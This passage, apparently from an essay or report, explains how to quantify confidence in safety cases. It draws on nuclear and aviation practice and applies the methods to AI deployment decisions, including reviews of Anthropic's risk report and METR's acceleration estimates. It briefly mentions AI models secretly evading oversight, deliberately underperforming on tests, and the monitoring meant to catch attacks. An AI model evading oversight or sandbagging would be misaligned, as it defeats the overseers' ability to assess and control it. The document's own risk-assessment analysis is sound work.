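British regulators faced the same problem with the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor. They were not confident enough that it would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000 and seem to have treated that as true. Littlewood asked what happens to "the other 10%" when a regulator is 90% confident in a claim.

Bishop and colleagues answered in 2011 by working out the worst case. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.001, and will say nothing else about it. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts the whole 99% at exactly 0.001 and the other 1% at certain failure. The chance that the next use fails is then

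0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%.

For a claimed rate *y* and a doubt *x*, the bound is *x* + *y* − *xy*. It can never be lower than the doubt, however low the claimed rate. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that claim.

To do better, the assessor must either reduce the doubt or know something about how bad the system could be if the claim is false.

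| What the assessor knows | Worst-case chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|
| 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 |
| The same, and the rate is certainly below 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| The same, and the rate is certainly below 1 in 100 | 1 in 920 |
| 99.9% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000, with no other limit | 1 in 500 |

These figures apply only to the next use. If the 1.1% were a constant failure rate, the system would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that chance is 36%, because the assessor is 99% confident that the system's failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000 uses.

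Even a strict limit on the worst-case failure rate can leave the bound far above the claimed rate. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of a system with 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion and an assumed worst-case rate of 1 in 1,000. The resulting bound is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate.

A fallback claim about how bad things could be if the main claim is wrong can lower the estimated risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, while the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight. Suppose the safety analysis also gives 90% confidence that, even if the main claim is wrong, the accident rate is no worse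 than 1 in 10,000. The risk then falls to about 1 in 9,000. This extra analysis would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right.

An AI developer whose main claim is that its filters block dangerous requests could add a fallback claim that it would notice an attack and withdraw the model before serious damage. The fallback should not depend on the same classifier as the filters.

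Failure-free use also lowers the bound, very quickly at first. In an example from the 2011 work, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the next use is 1.05% before the system has run, 0.085% after ten failure-free uses, and 0.054% after a hundred. The early drop is steep because even one success rules out a system that always fails. But the bound never falls below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) unless the assessor can support a further claim, such as that the system might have no faults.

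This helps much less with rare catastrophes. In the example of the billion-dollar attack, ten years without an attack would only reduce the 1% doubt about the argument to 0.9%, because even a model with a 1 in 100 yearly risk would probably cause no attack in that time. The developer would learn more from near misses, if its monitoring can detect them.

### Estimating the chance of a flaw

The most direct evidence would be a record of how often comparable safety cases proved wrong. Aviation has a partial record. Strigini (2023) points to airworthiness directives, which order repairs to dangerous flaws in aircraft that regulators had already approved, and to the Boeing 737 MAX. AI has no such record, and by the 3/*n* rule, a developer relying on track record alone would need about 300 comparable safety cases without a serious flaw to support putting the chance that its own case is wrong as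 low as 1%.

Until then, an assessor can look at error rates in other careful work. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and audits that found errors in 88% of spreadsheets. Most such errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, so these rates are too high to use directly. But safety work also contains errors, such as the mismatch between the tables and the results in Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network.

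Ord and colleagues suggest estimating separately the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct, then multiplying the three. In an AI safety case, the theory might be that test scores predict what attackers can do. The model would be the list of attackers, methods and targets, and the calculations would include the code that runs the grader. If the three chances are 95%, 90% and 99%, the argument has about an 85% chance of being sound.

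A model can fail even when the theory behind it is well understood. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, because their model ignored reactions involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers had good reason to be careful because they knew the stakes were high.

The more flaws outside reviewers would catch, the more their review reduces the doubt. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and a review would find such a flaw 70% of the time. If the reviewers find nothing, the doubt falls to 3.2%. A second equally good, independent review would reduce it to 1%, but one with the same blind spots would leave it at 3.2%. Rereading the document therefore reduces the doubt less than repeating the work. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people redo the calculations, that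 someone estimate the same risk from a different theory, and that a "red" team argue for danger against a "blue" team that tries to be objective.

### Hazards missing from the list

Reviewers can check what a safety case contains more easily than they can notice what it omits. Bloomfield and Rushby include a sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. Doubt about this sideclaim lowers confidence in the safety case, but it does not show how much risk a missing hazard would add.

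A developer can estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list hazards separately and counting the overlap, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The combined list has 46, so about four are missing. More are probably missing, because both teams will find the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones. The developer can also count how many past incidents involved a hazard that was not on its list at the time.

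The danger of the missing hazards matters more than their number, and neither count measures it. The table splits the 1% doubt from the first example among three kinds of flaw, again with invented figures.

| State of the argument | Chance | Yearly risk in that case | Contribution, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Error in a calculation | 0.3% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 |
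| Grader misses a type of harm | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Serious hazard missing from the list | 0.2% | 1 in 100 | 20 |

The total is about 26 per million, or 1 in 38,000. A missing hazard is the least likely of the three flaws but contributes three-quarters of the risk. The total is lower than the original 1 in 10,000 only because the assessor claims that most flaws would do limited damage, and that claim needs its own evidence for each flaw.

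### Is the extra term only guesswork?

A developer could object, with some justification, that an assessor's two guesses can outweigh months of analysis. Suppose the assessor puts the chance of a flaw between 0.3% and 3%, and the risk given a flaw between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The total risk could then be anywhere from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 330. The extra term also hides differences between systems. If one model's argument gives a risk of one in a million and another's gives one in 100 million, applying the same guesses of 1% and 1 in 100 to both puts each at about 1 in 10,000.

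But leaving the term out amounts to setting it to zero, which is the least plausible guess. Even the most favourable figure in that wide range is four times the risk the argument gives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, adds that people who have to choose cannot avoid using rough probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Another objection is that if an argument is wrong, the true risk could just as well be lower than its estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general. But when an argument gives an extremely low probability, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate.

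Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. That reply does not cover an AI model that could help attackers, because releasing the model could plausibly lead to harm and there is no equally plausible way for withholding it to do so.

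They also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall estimate is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The objection about guesswork is a good reason to report the inputs separately. A board that sees only "1 in 10,000" can't tell whether the developer should improve the model or the argument. If it also sees the one in a million, the 1% and the 1 in 100, it can ask for evidence on the last two, which are the guesses that determine the total. British safety regulators already expect companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a study group on nuclear software recommended a matching duty to be as confident as reasonably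 practicable, but regulators had not adopted it by 2007.

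## Checking whether the method gives trustworthy numbers

An assessor can apply every rule of a method correctly and still report an unreliable figure. Outcomes seldom show whether the figure was right. If a developer is 95% confident that its model is safe and a year passes without a disaster, the right figure could still have been 70%. It is easier to test the method itself by applying it to an argument whose answer is obvious and checking the number it produces.

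Graydon and Holloway tested twelve published methods this way at NASA in 2016. Five used Bayesian networks, six used systems that record ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' worked example, then altered it slightly so that a sensible answer was obvious. They kept the inventors' weights and rules wherever they could, so that nobody could blame the result on misuse of the method.

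Nine of the twelve gave implausible answers. The other three don't count as passes, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third had one that was unsuitable for building variants.

A network pattern from a European project called SERENE estimates how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, then combines the two estimates. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, but paired them differently. The worst failure is among the rarest in one system and is the most common in the other. The network gives both systems the same result, even though their expected harm differs by a factor of about a million. An AI developer can easily lose the same information by rating the likelihood and severity of misuse separately, without pairing them for each scenario.

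### One bad hazard among twenty-one

In a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, the assessor rates evidence by belief, disbelief and uncertainty, as in subjective logic. The method averages these ratings when a claim covers several hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs give each of the first 20 a belief of 0.8, and other evidence gives the last a belief of 0.815. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, and lowered the belief for that hazard to 0.05.

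| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Worthless proof for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Worthless proof for hazard 20, with hazards 1 to 19 merged into one | 0.555 | 0.370 | 0.075 |

A board that saw belief fall from 0.801 to 0.765 would not guess that one hazard had no sound evidence behind it. A method by Zeng, Lu and Zhong was even less sensitive. When confidence in one of an engine's four software safety requirements went from very high to very low, the share of belief in the top grade for overall safety fell only from 98.8% to 97.3%.

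Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this cannot happen in their scheme, because assessors must accept every subclaim as true before anyone calculates a probability. A subclaim with a belief of 0.05 would fail, and the assessors would stop and repair the argument.

That answers the example as NASA wrote it. It works less well for a subclaim that is merely doubtful, because Bloomfield and Rushby set no level of confidence below which a claim stops counting as true. Suppose the assessors accept 20 hazards at 99% and one at 70%. Under the averaging rule, overall confidence is 97.6%, although the chance that the system is safe against all 21 cannot exceed 70%. Someone who reads only the total, and not the individual claims, would miss the weak figure. Bloomfield and Rushby also ran their own calculation on the seven-day shutdown, where one subclaim had 48% confidence, although a strict logical check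 would have ruled that out.

### Splitting a claim

The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them. Graydon and Holloway merged hazards 1 to 19 into one, changing neither the system nor the evidence. Dividing the total for the resulting three claims by three gives the belief in safety shown in the table, 0.555, which would probably not change the verdict. They reported that belief fell to 0.079, enough to turn acceptance into rejection, but that figure comes from dividing the same total by 21. The counterexample is weaker with the corrected figure but still holds, since merging the hazards alone changed belief by 0.21.

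Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version, in which two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If ten smaller subclaims replace the first, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived because real arguments divide at natural points, and because confidence in each smaller piece would be lower, as it would be if someone split one test campaign into ten short ones.

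They are right about evidence but not about hazards. If a system is safe against all cyberattacks, it is safe against phishing, so confidence in the narrower claim can't be lower than confidence in the broader one. Splitting a hazard into narrower ones should therefore leave confidence in each claim unchanged or higher, which makes the distortion worse.

Their own formula contains a better answer. It weights each subclaim by its share of the total risk. If the original claim carried half the risk, each of the ten pieces carries a twentieth, and

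10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%,

the same as before the split. The trouble comes from equal weights, which every published example that gave weights for hazards had used.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

The network pattern that hardly reacted to its hazard list came from Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The assessor is 90% confident that the designers eliminated the two listed hazards, and confidence in safety stayed above 86% even when Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%. (Bloomfield and Rushby's account gives the lower input as 0.01%, which would make almost no difference.)

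The cause is one entry in a probability table, which gives the premises an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete and the missing information is obtainable. In every other case the chance is 100%. Confidence in safety therefore can't fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, whatever the assessor thinks of the list. The inventors called the table "very arbitrary".

The results also don't match the printed inputs. They require a 20% chance that the missing information is obtainable, but the input table gives 85%. With 85%, confidence in safety would fall to 74.7%, still far too high for someone almost certain that the list has gaps.

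Bloomfield and Rushby's reply is strongest here. They multiply by confidence in the list, which gives 89.9% for the good list and 0.09% for the bad one, and they would have rejected the argument with the bad list before calculating anything. Their method clearly responds to the input, but it may respond too much, because a system with an incomplete hazard list can still be safe. If an assessor thought such a system had a one in three chance of containing no other serious hazard, the right answer would be about 30%.

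### Recording ignorance separately from disbelief

Most of the six methods that record ignorance separately use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with a noisy sensor that detects the colour of a signal light. In an invented example, the weights might be 0.5 for green, 0.1 for red, 0.2 for "yellow or green" and 0.2 for "any colour". Belief in green is the weight assigned to green alone, 0.5. The plausibility of green is one minus the belief that the light is not green, or 0.9, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance.

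In Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, each set of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty corresponds to a distribution over possible probabilities. This distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

Possibility theory instead gives each claim two scores. The claim's possibility is how compatible it is with what the assessor knows, and its necessity is one minus the possibility of its opposite. A claim that nobody has examined is fully possible but has a necessity of zero. When several claims must all be true, the assessor takes the lowest necessity instead of multiplying. Twenty claims with a necessity of 0.95 therefore give 0.95, whereas multiplying twenty independent probabilities of 95% gives 36%. This keeps a long argument from scoring low just because it has many claims, but it also gives twenty slightly doubtful claims the same score as one.

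### The same evidence in two systems

The 0.815 for hazard 21 came from two pieces of evidence, a fault tree analysis and a set of test results. Dempster's rule, the original way to combine sources in Dempster-Shafer theory, multiplies every number from one source by every number from the other. Support for the claim comes from the cases where both sources favour it, or where one favours it and the other is uncertain:

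0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66.

In the same way, 0.09 counts against the claim and 0.06 is uncertain. The remaining 0.19 is conflict, where one source supports the claim and the other contradicts it. The rule discards the conflict and divides the other three values by 0.81.

Subjective logic first converts each rating into counts of evidence. The count for the claim is 2 × belief/uncertainty, and the count against it is 2 × disbelief/uncertainty. The analysis is equivalent to 7 results for the claim and 1 against, and the testing to 3.3 for and 1.3 against. Cumulative fusion, the rule for independent sources, adds these counts and converts the totals back into a rating.

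| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis alone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Testing alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Both, by subjective logic | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

An assessor who had to bet might split the uncertainty equally between true and false. Taken separately, the two sources would then give 80% and 65%. Combining them gives 85% with Dempster's rule, higher than either, and 77% with subjective logic, between the two. Both calculations are done correctly. Dempster's rule treats the sources as two witnesses to one fact, so their agreement raises the combined figure. Subjective logic treats them as two samples from one record of successes and failures, so the weaker sample pulls the combined figure below the stronger one. Many claims in a safety case could be read either way, and a developer who hasn't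 said which reading applies can choose the higher number.

### Are these systems worth the trouble?

The method handles some extreme inputs well. When Herd and colleagues removed all belief from the evidence in their worked argument and left only uncertainty, the top claim also came out as pure uncertainty. A method that uses a single probability would have needed a starting figure. Their rule for subclaims that must all be true also never lets disbelief in the combination fall below disbelief in any one of them. Under this rule, the worthless proof for hazard 20, with a disbelief of 0.9, would have given the combined claim a disbelief of at least 0.9.

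Whether a method stops strong evidence from hiding weak or contrary evidence depends more on its rule for combining claims than on whether it records disbelief separately. Six of the methods that Graydon and Holloway tested failed to prevent this, and four of those six recorded disbelief separately.

When sources disagree strongly, Dempster's rule can also assign certainty to an explanation that each of them considers very unlikely. Suppose two investigators explain why a model failed a test. One is 99% sure of a bug in the grader, the other is 99% sure of deliberate underperformance, and each gives the remaining 1% to bad luck. Bad luck is the only explanation that both allow, so the rule discards the other two and treats bad luck as certain. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many proposed replacements for the rule as a sign that the question remains unsettled. They also think these methods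 try to do too much by checking the logic, weighing the objections and measuring the strength of what is left in one calculation.

Even specialists can confuse ignorance with disbelief. Herd and colleagues vary an assumption in their example and label one setting "full uncertainty", but its values (belief 0, disbelief 1, uncertainty 0) represent certainty that the assumption is false.

A more practical argument for subjective logic is that it can update a safety case while the system runs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tries this on software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. A monitor then checks the software in blocks of ten video frames and counts a violation whenever the software misses at least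 half the cones in a frame. Blocks without violations raise confidence slowly, and a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

The penalty is deliberately not Bayesian. A Bayesian update would add ten bad observations to the original counts and lower belief only to 0.952, too little for anyone to notice. The faster rule makes sense as an alarm, but the figure after a penalty is hard to interpret as a probability because it is neither the detector's success rate nor the chance that the claim is true. The demonstration was also a simulation in which the monitor knew where every cone was. On a real road, it would need another way to find out what the detector had missed.

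### Cost, and what practitioners make of it

Diemert and Weber estimate that assessing an argument of about 350 nodes takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. Their own method, Certus, takes 13 hours. It builds on possibility theory and lets assessors choose from nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain". A Bayesian network takes 14 hours and a Dempster-Shafer method takes 26, mainly because it needs two judgements for each piece of evidence. All three figures assume that software defaults are good enough for four-fifths of the decisions. Certus would take 270 hours if an assessor had to write out every rule in full.

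Diemert and Weber say their times per decision are guesses. Most of the total comes from the five minutes they allow for each judgement about evidence, since they allow only 30 seconds for each choice about how to combine claims. If each judgement about evidence took an hour, the Bayesian network would take about 135 hours and the Dempster-Shafer method about 268. That is still a small amount of work for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, but a serious burden if the model changes every few weeks.

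Thirteen of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* named additional work as a barrier, making it the most common one. Twelve complained of inadequate guidance and ten of results that were hard to interpret. One asked what a regulator would make of 86% confidence that a system wouldn't hurt anyone.

Even so, 16 of the same 19 interviewees thought that assessing confidence should be mandatory or at least recommended. All of them relied on review, and 12 had looked for defeaters. One described an organisation that began looking for them after producing several safety cases and found about 25 problems it had missed, roughly half of them hard to fix. No interviewee reported a comparable success from quantifying confidence. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

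### Evidence that any method works

Only two of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined came with data from people. Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge steps of an argument by hand. The formulas they were testing differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 grades on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own answers differed when they judged the same step twice (0.62 to 1.03 grades). But Cyra and Górski had used the same experiment to tune the formulas, and the students may have been wrong.

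For the other method, Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Their answers reflect how persuasive the presentation was at least as much as how accurate the method is.

Graydon and Holloway would like to see whether systems with higher assessed confidence have fewer accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, as in nuclear power, where one American core-damage accident was too little data to test the estimates. An AI developer could start with the argument's leaf claims that can be checked within months, such as whether monitoring will detect a staged attack within a day. If assessors gave 200 such claims 95% confidence each, about ten should turn out false. A controlled experiment could be even quicker. Researchers could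 plant a known flaw in half of a set of arguments and compare how much it lowers confidence among assessors who use the method and those who don't.

### Checks for a reviewer

Reviewers can't wait for those studies, but they can test the safety case at hand. The first check is to recalculate the result from the printed inputs, because the published examples from NASA, Zhao and colleagues, and Bloomfield and Rushby all contain figures that don't follow from their own tables. Four further checks need little more than a spreadsheet and help from a few colleagues.

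1. Sensitivity to each input. Move every input across the range that the assessors consider reasonable and record how far the top figure moves. With seven necessary components at 99.3%, lowering one to 95% takes the total from 95% to 91%. If an important input barely moves the total, the method may be ignoring it, as Zhao and colleagues' network ignored the hazard list.

2. Invariance to splitting claims. Divide a claim in two, or merge two into one, without changing the evidence. If two independent halves must both be true, a 95% claim needs about 97.5% for each. An assessor who writes 95% for both out of habit will get 90%. Different people should assess the two versions, so that nobody adjusts the numbers to match.

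3. Response to an extreme input. Set each necessary claim to zero in turn, after writing down how much confidence ought to survive without it. Then remove all the evidence. The method should return either complete uncertainty or whatever the assessor believed at the start.

4. Agreement between independent assessors. Have at least two people assess the same argument without consulting each other. Small differences grow quickly. Across 50 independent claims that must all be true, an assessor who gives each one 99% arrives at 61%, and one who gives each 98% arrives at 36%. If the totals fall on opposite sides of the required level, the number can't settle the decision. Close agreement is necessary but proves little by itself, because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

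## Using the number in a deployment decision

Suppose a board will release a model only if the yearly probability of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1 in 1,000. Its assessors give it a distribution for that probability, so the board needs a rule for comparing the distribution with the limit. It could compare the mean or an upper percentile with the limit, or require a stated level of confidence that the probability is within the limit.

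Two hypothetical models show how much the choice matters. The distribution for model A is lognormal, with a median of 1 in 5,000 and an error factor of 10. For model B, the assessors are 97% confident that the safety argument is sound. They put the probability at 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 20 if it is unsound.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,900: release | 1 in 630: refuse |
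| 95th percentile of at most 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500: refuse | 1 in 10,000: release |
| At least 80% confidence in 1 in 1,000 or less | 87%: release | 97%: release |

The percentile and confidence rules differ only in the level they require, because a 95th percentile below the limit is the same as 95% confidence of being below it. Neither rule accounts for how bad the remaining cases are. If model B's figure in those cases were 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 20, the model would still pass both.

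The mean does take account of them, and over a single year it equals the assessors' overall probability of an attack, which is what the board most needs to know. But it can depend heavily on the figure with the least evidence, here the 1 in 20. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile when the error factor exceeds about 220. A board could apply its limit to the mean and use the percentile to judge the uncertainty that the mean doesn't show.

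### Nuclear limits and the rules beside them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly compares mean risk estimates with its safety goals. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Those risks are hard to calculate, so the NRC instead checks that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Probabilistic risk assessments of 61 American reactors give an average of once in 21,000 reactor-years, about half the limit.

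The goal matters most when an operator wants to make a change, such as testing a pump less often. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, the operator calculates how much the change would raise the yearly core-damage frequency. An increase below 1 in a million counts as very small. The NRC will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total stays under 1 in 10,000, and normally won't consider a larger increase. The operator must also keep several layers of defence and adequate safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because a small calculated increase cannot make up for failing the other requirements.

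Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets its targets in pairs. For a member of the public near a site, the yearly risk of death from accidents should be below 1 in 10,000, and the objective is 1 in a million. Even after reaching either figure, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means making every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit, though inspectors stop looking for further improvements once the risk is below the objective. The operator must also show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant can withstand a set of design-basis faults.

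Touzet and colleagues found the same mixture of probabilities and fixed requirements in aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They want it for AI too, but nobody can yet guarantee much about the inside of a language model. Fixed requirements are easier to write for the equipment around the model. For example, an inspector could check that no traffic bypasses the filter.

### What AI rules ask for

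The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a calculation. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model how a systemic risk could lead to harm and to estimate the harm's probability and severity. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the "state of the art" methods it calls for, and researchers have not agreed on any. The Code also accepts an estimate in words, such as "moderate", and lets each signatory define acceptable risk.

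California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets the size of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident, but it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without specifying a probability. A developer can therefore comply with the law without publishing a probability of harm.

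### What developers publish

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leads to yes-or-no findings on whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of some dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leads to a finding on whether a model has reached a "critical capability level". Both frameworks start from what a model can do, and Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk rather than a measure of it.

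Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades risk in words, although its argument about misalignment has the form of a calculation. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, the company divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. For each, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. The inputs are phrases such as "very unlikely", for the probability of misalignment that is severe, pervasive and unknown to the company, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", for the harm from it.

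Probabilities are hard to multiply when they are expressed as phrases. One reader might take these two phrases to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and a 75% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 0.25% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, 18 times as high, yet both readers could agree that the result is "low".

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims imply a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. The report also acknowledges that many of its claims would fail together if models could secretly evade oversight. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that it has dealt with each. Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that success against dangers a company has prepared for is weak evidence about the ones it hasn't thought of.

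### METR and the factor of two

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has twice reviewed Anthropic's grade for the danger from models that automate research. It found the evidence for the February grade of "very low" inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the grade only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

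In August, Anthropic also had a numerical threshold to consider. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The public report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97.

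METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Much of this disagreement is about the decision rule. An estimate of 1.97 passes if only the central figure counts, but would fail if the company had to be 90% confident that the true value was below 2. The second rule is better for an early warning, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one.

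METR's own estimate for October was also about 2. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, the rate of progress had risen by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only errors in the scores, not what nuclear analysts would call model uncertainty. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' AI models lowered the figure to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

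On 6 November Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders can't repeat most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under tighter conditions for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could check it without publishing it.

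### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Supporters of numerical thresholds want to compare developers and hold them to account. The METR episode supports their case, because outsiders could dispute "a factor of 2" in a way they could never have disputed "dramatic acceleration". It also supports critics who warn of false precision, because people argued about 1.97 when the data could not distinguish 1.5 from 2.8. A required level of confidence would have helped by making the width of the interval part of the test.

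Another objection is that developers will tune the inputs. If a risk estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, a developer can lower each by 20%, well within the range of honest disagreement, and cut the estimate by about two-thirds. But a developer can tune a verbal grade even more easily, and a reviewer can't recalculate a verbal grade.

Developers can also move the threshold. The August report lists revised definitions of two of Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to modify its threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it and seems harmless. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening but wants this to be much harder while a decision is pending. A developer could make it harder by applying a looser threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun.

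The hardest disagreement is over who decides how much risk is tolerable. In nuclear power a public regulator sets the limit, whereas AI developers mostly set their own, and the people who would suffer from an attack have little say. Touzet and colleagues leave the level to policymakers. In the scheme they sketch, developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. Jackson and colleagues describe a stricter tradition, in the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, of treating some risks as intolerable and prohibiting their source. That avoids negotiating a tolerable level, but somebody still has to judge whether an AI model falls under the prohibition. For a harm that has never happened, that judgement also depends on probability.

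### Reporting the result and choosing the next test

A board deciding whether to deploy model A needs more than the estimate of 1 in 1,900. It also needs the 90% range, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, and the inputs that account for most of its width. The board should also see the conditions under which the estimate holds, such as access only through the developer's servers, filters running on all traffic and a maximum number of users. The chance that the argument is wrong should appear separately, along with the risk if it is.

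Knowing the main inputs also helps in choosing which test to run next. Suppose model A's risk is the product of two independent lognormal factors, the number of capable attackers and how much the model helps them. The second factor accounts for two-thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale, and the board requires a 95th percentile of at most 1 in 1,000. If the median stayed the same, learning the exact number of attackers would lower the 95th percentile from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 760, which is still too high. Learning exactly how much the model helps would instead lower it to about 1 in 1,300, and the board could approve the release.

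Model B's mean is over the limit, and further measurement of the 1 in 10,000 can't bring it under, because the 3% doubt about the argument contributes 1 in 670 by itself. An outside review might bring it under. Suppose reviewers would find a fatal flaw 70% of the time if there were one, and never report one that wasn't there. There would then be a 98% chance of a clean review, which would cut the doubt to 0.9% and the mean to about 1 in 1,800, within the limit. Whether a test is worth running depends on the probability that it changes the decision, how much harm or lost benefit the change would avoid, and what the test costs.

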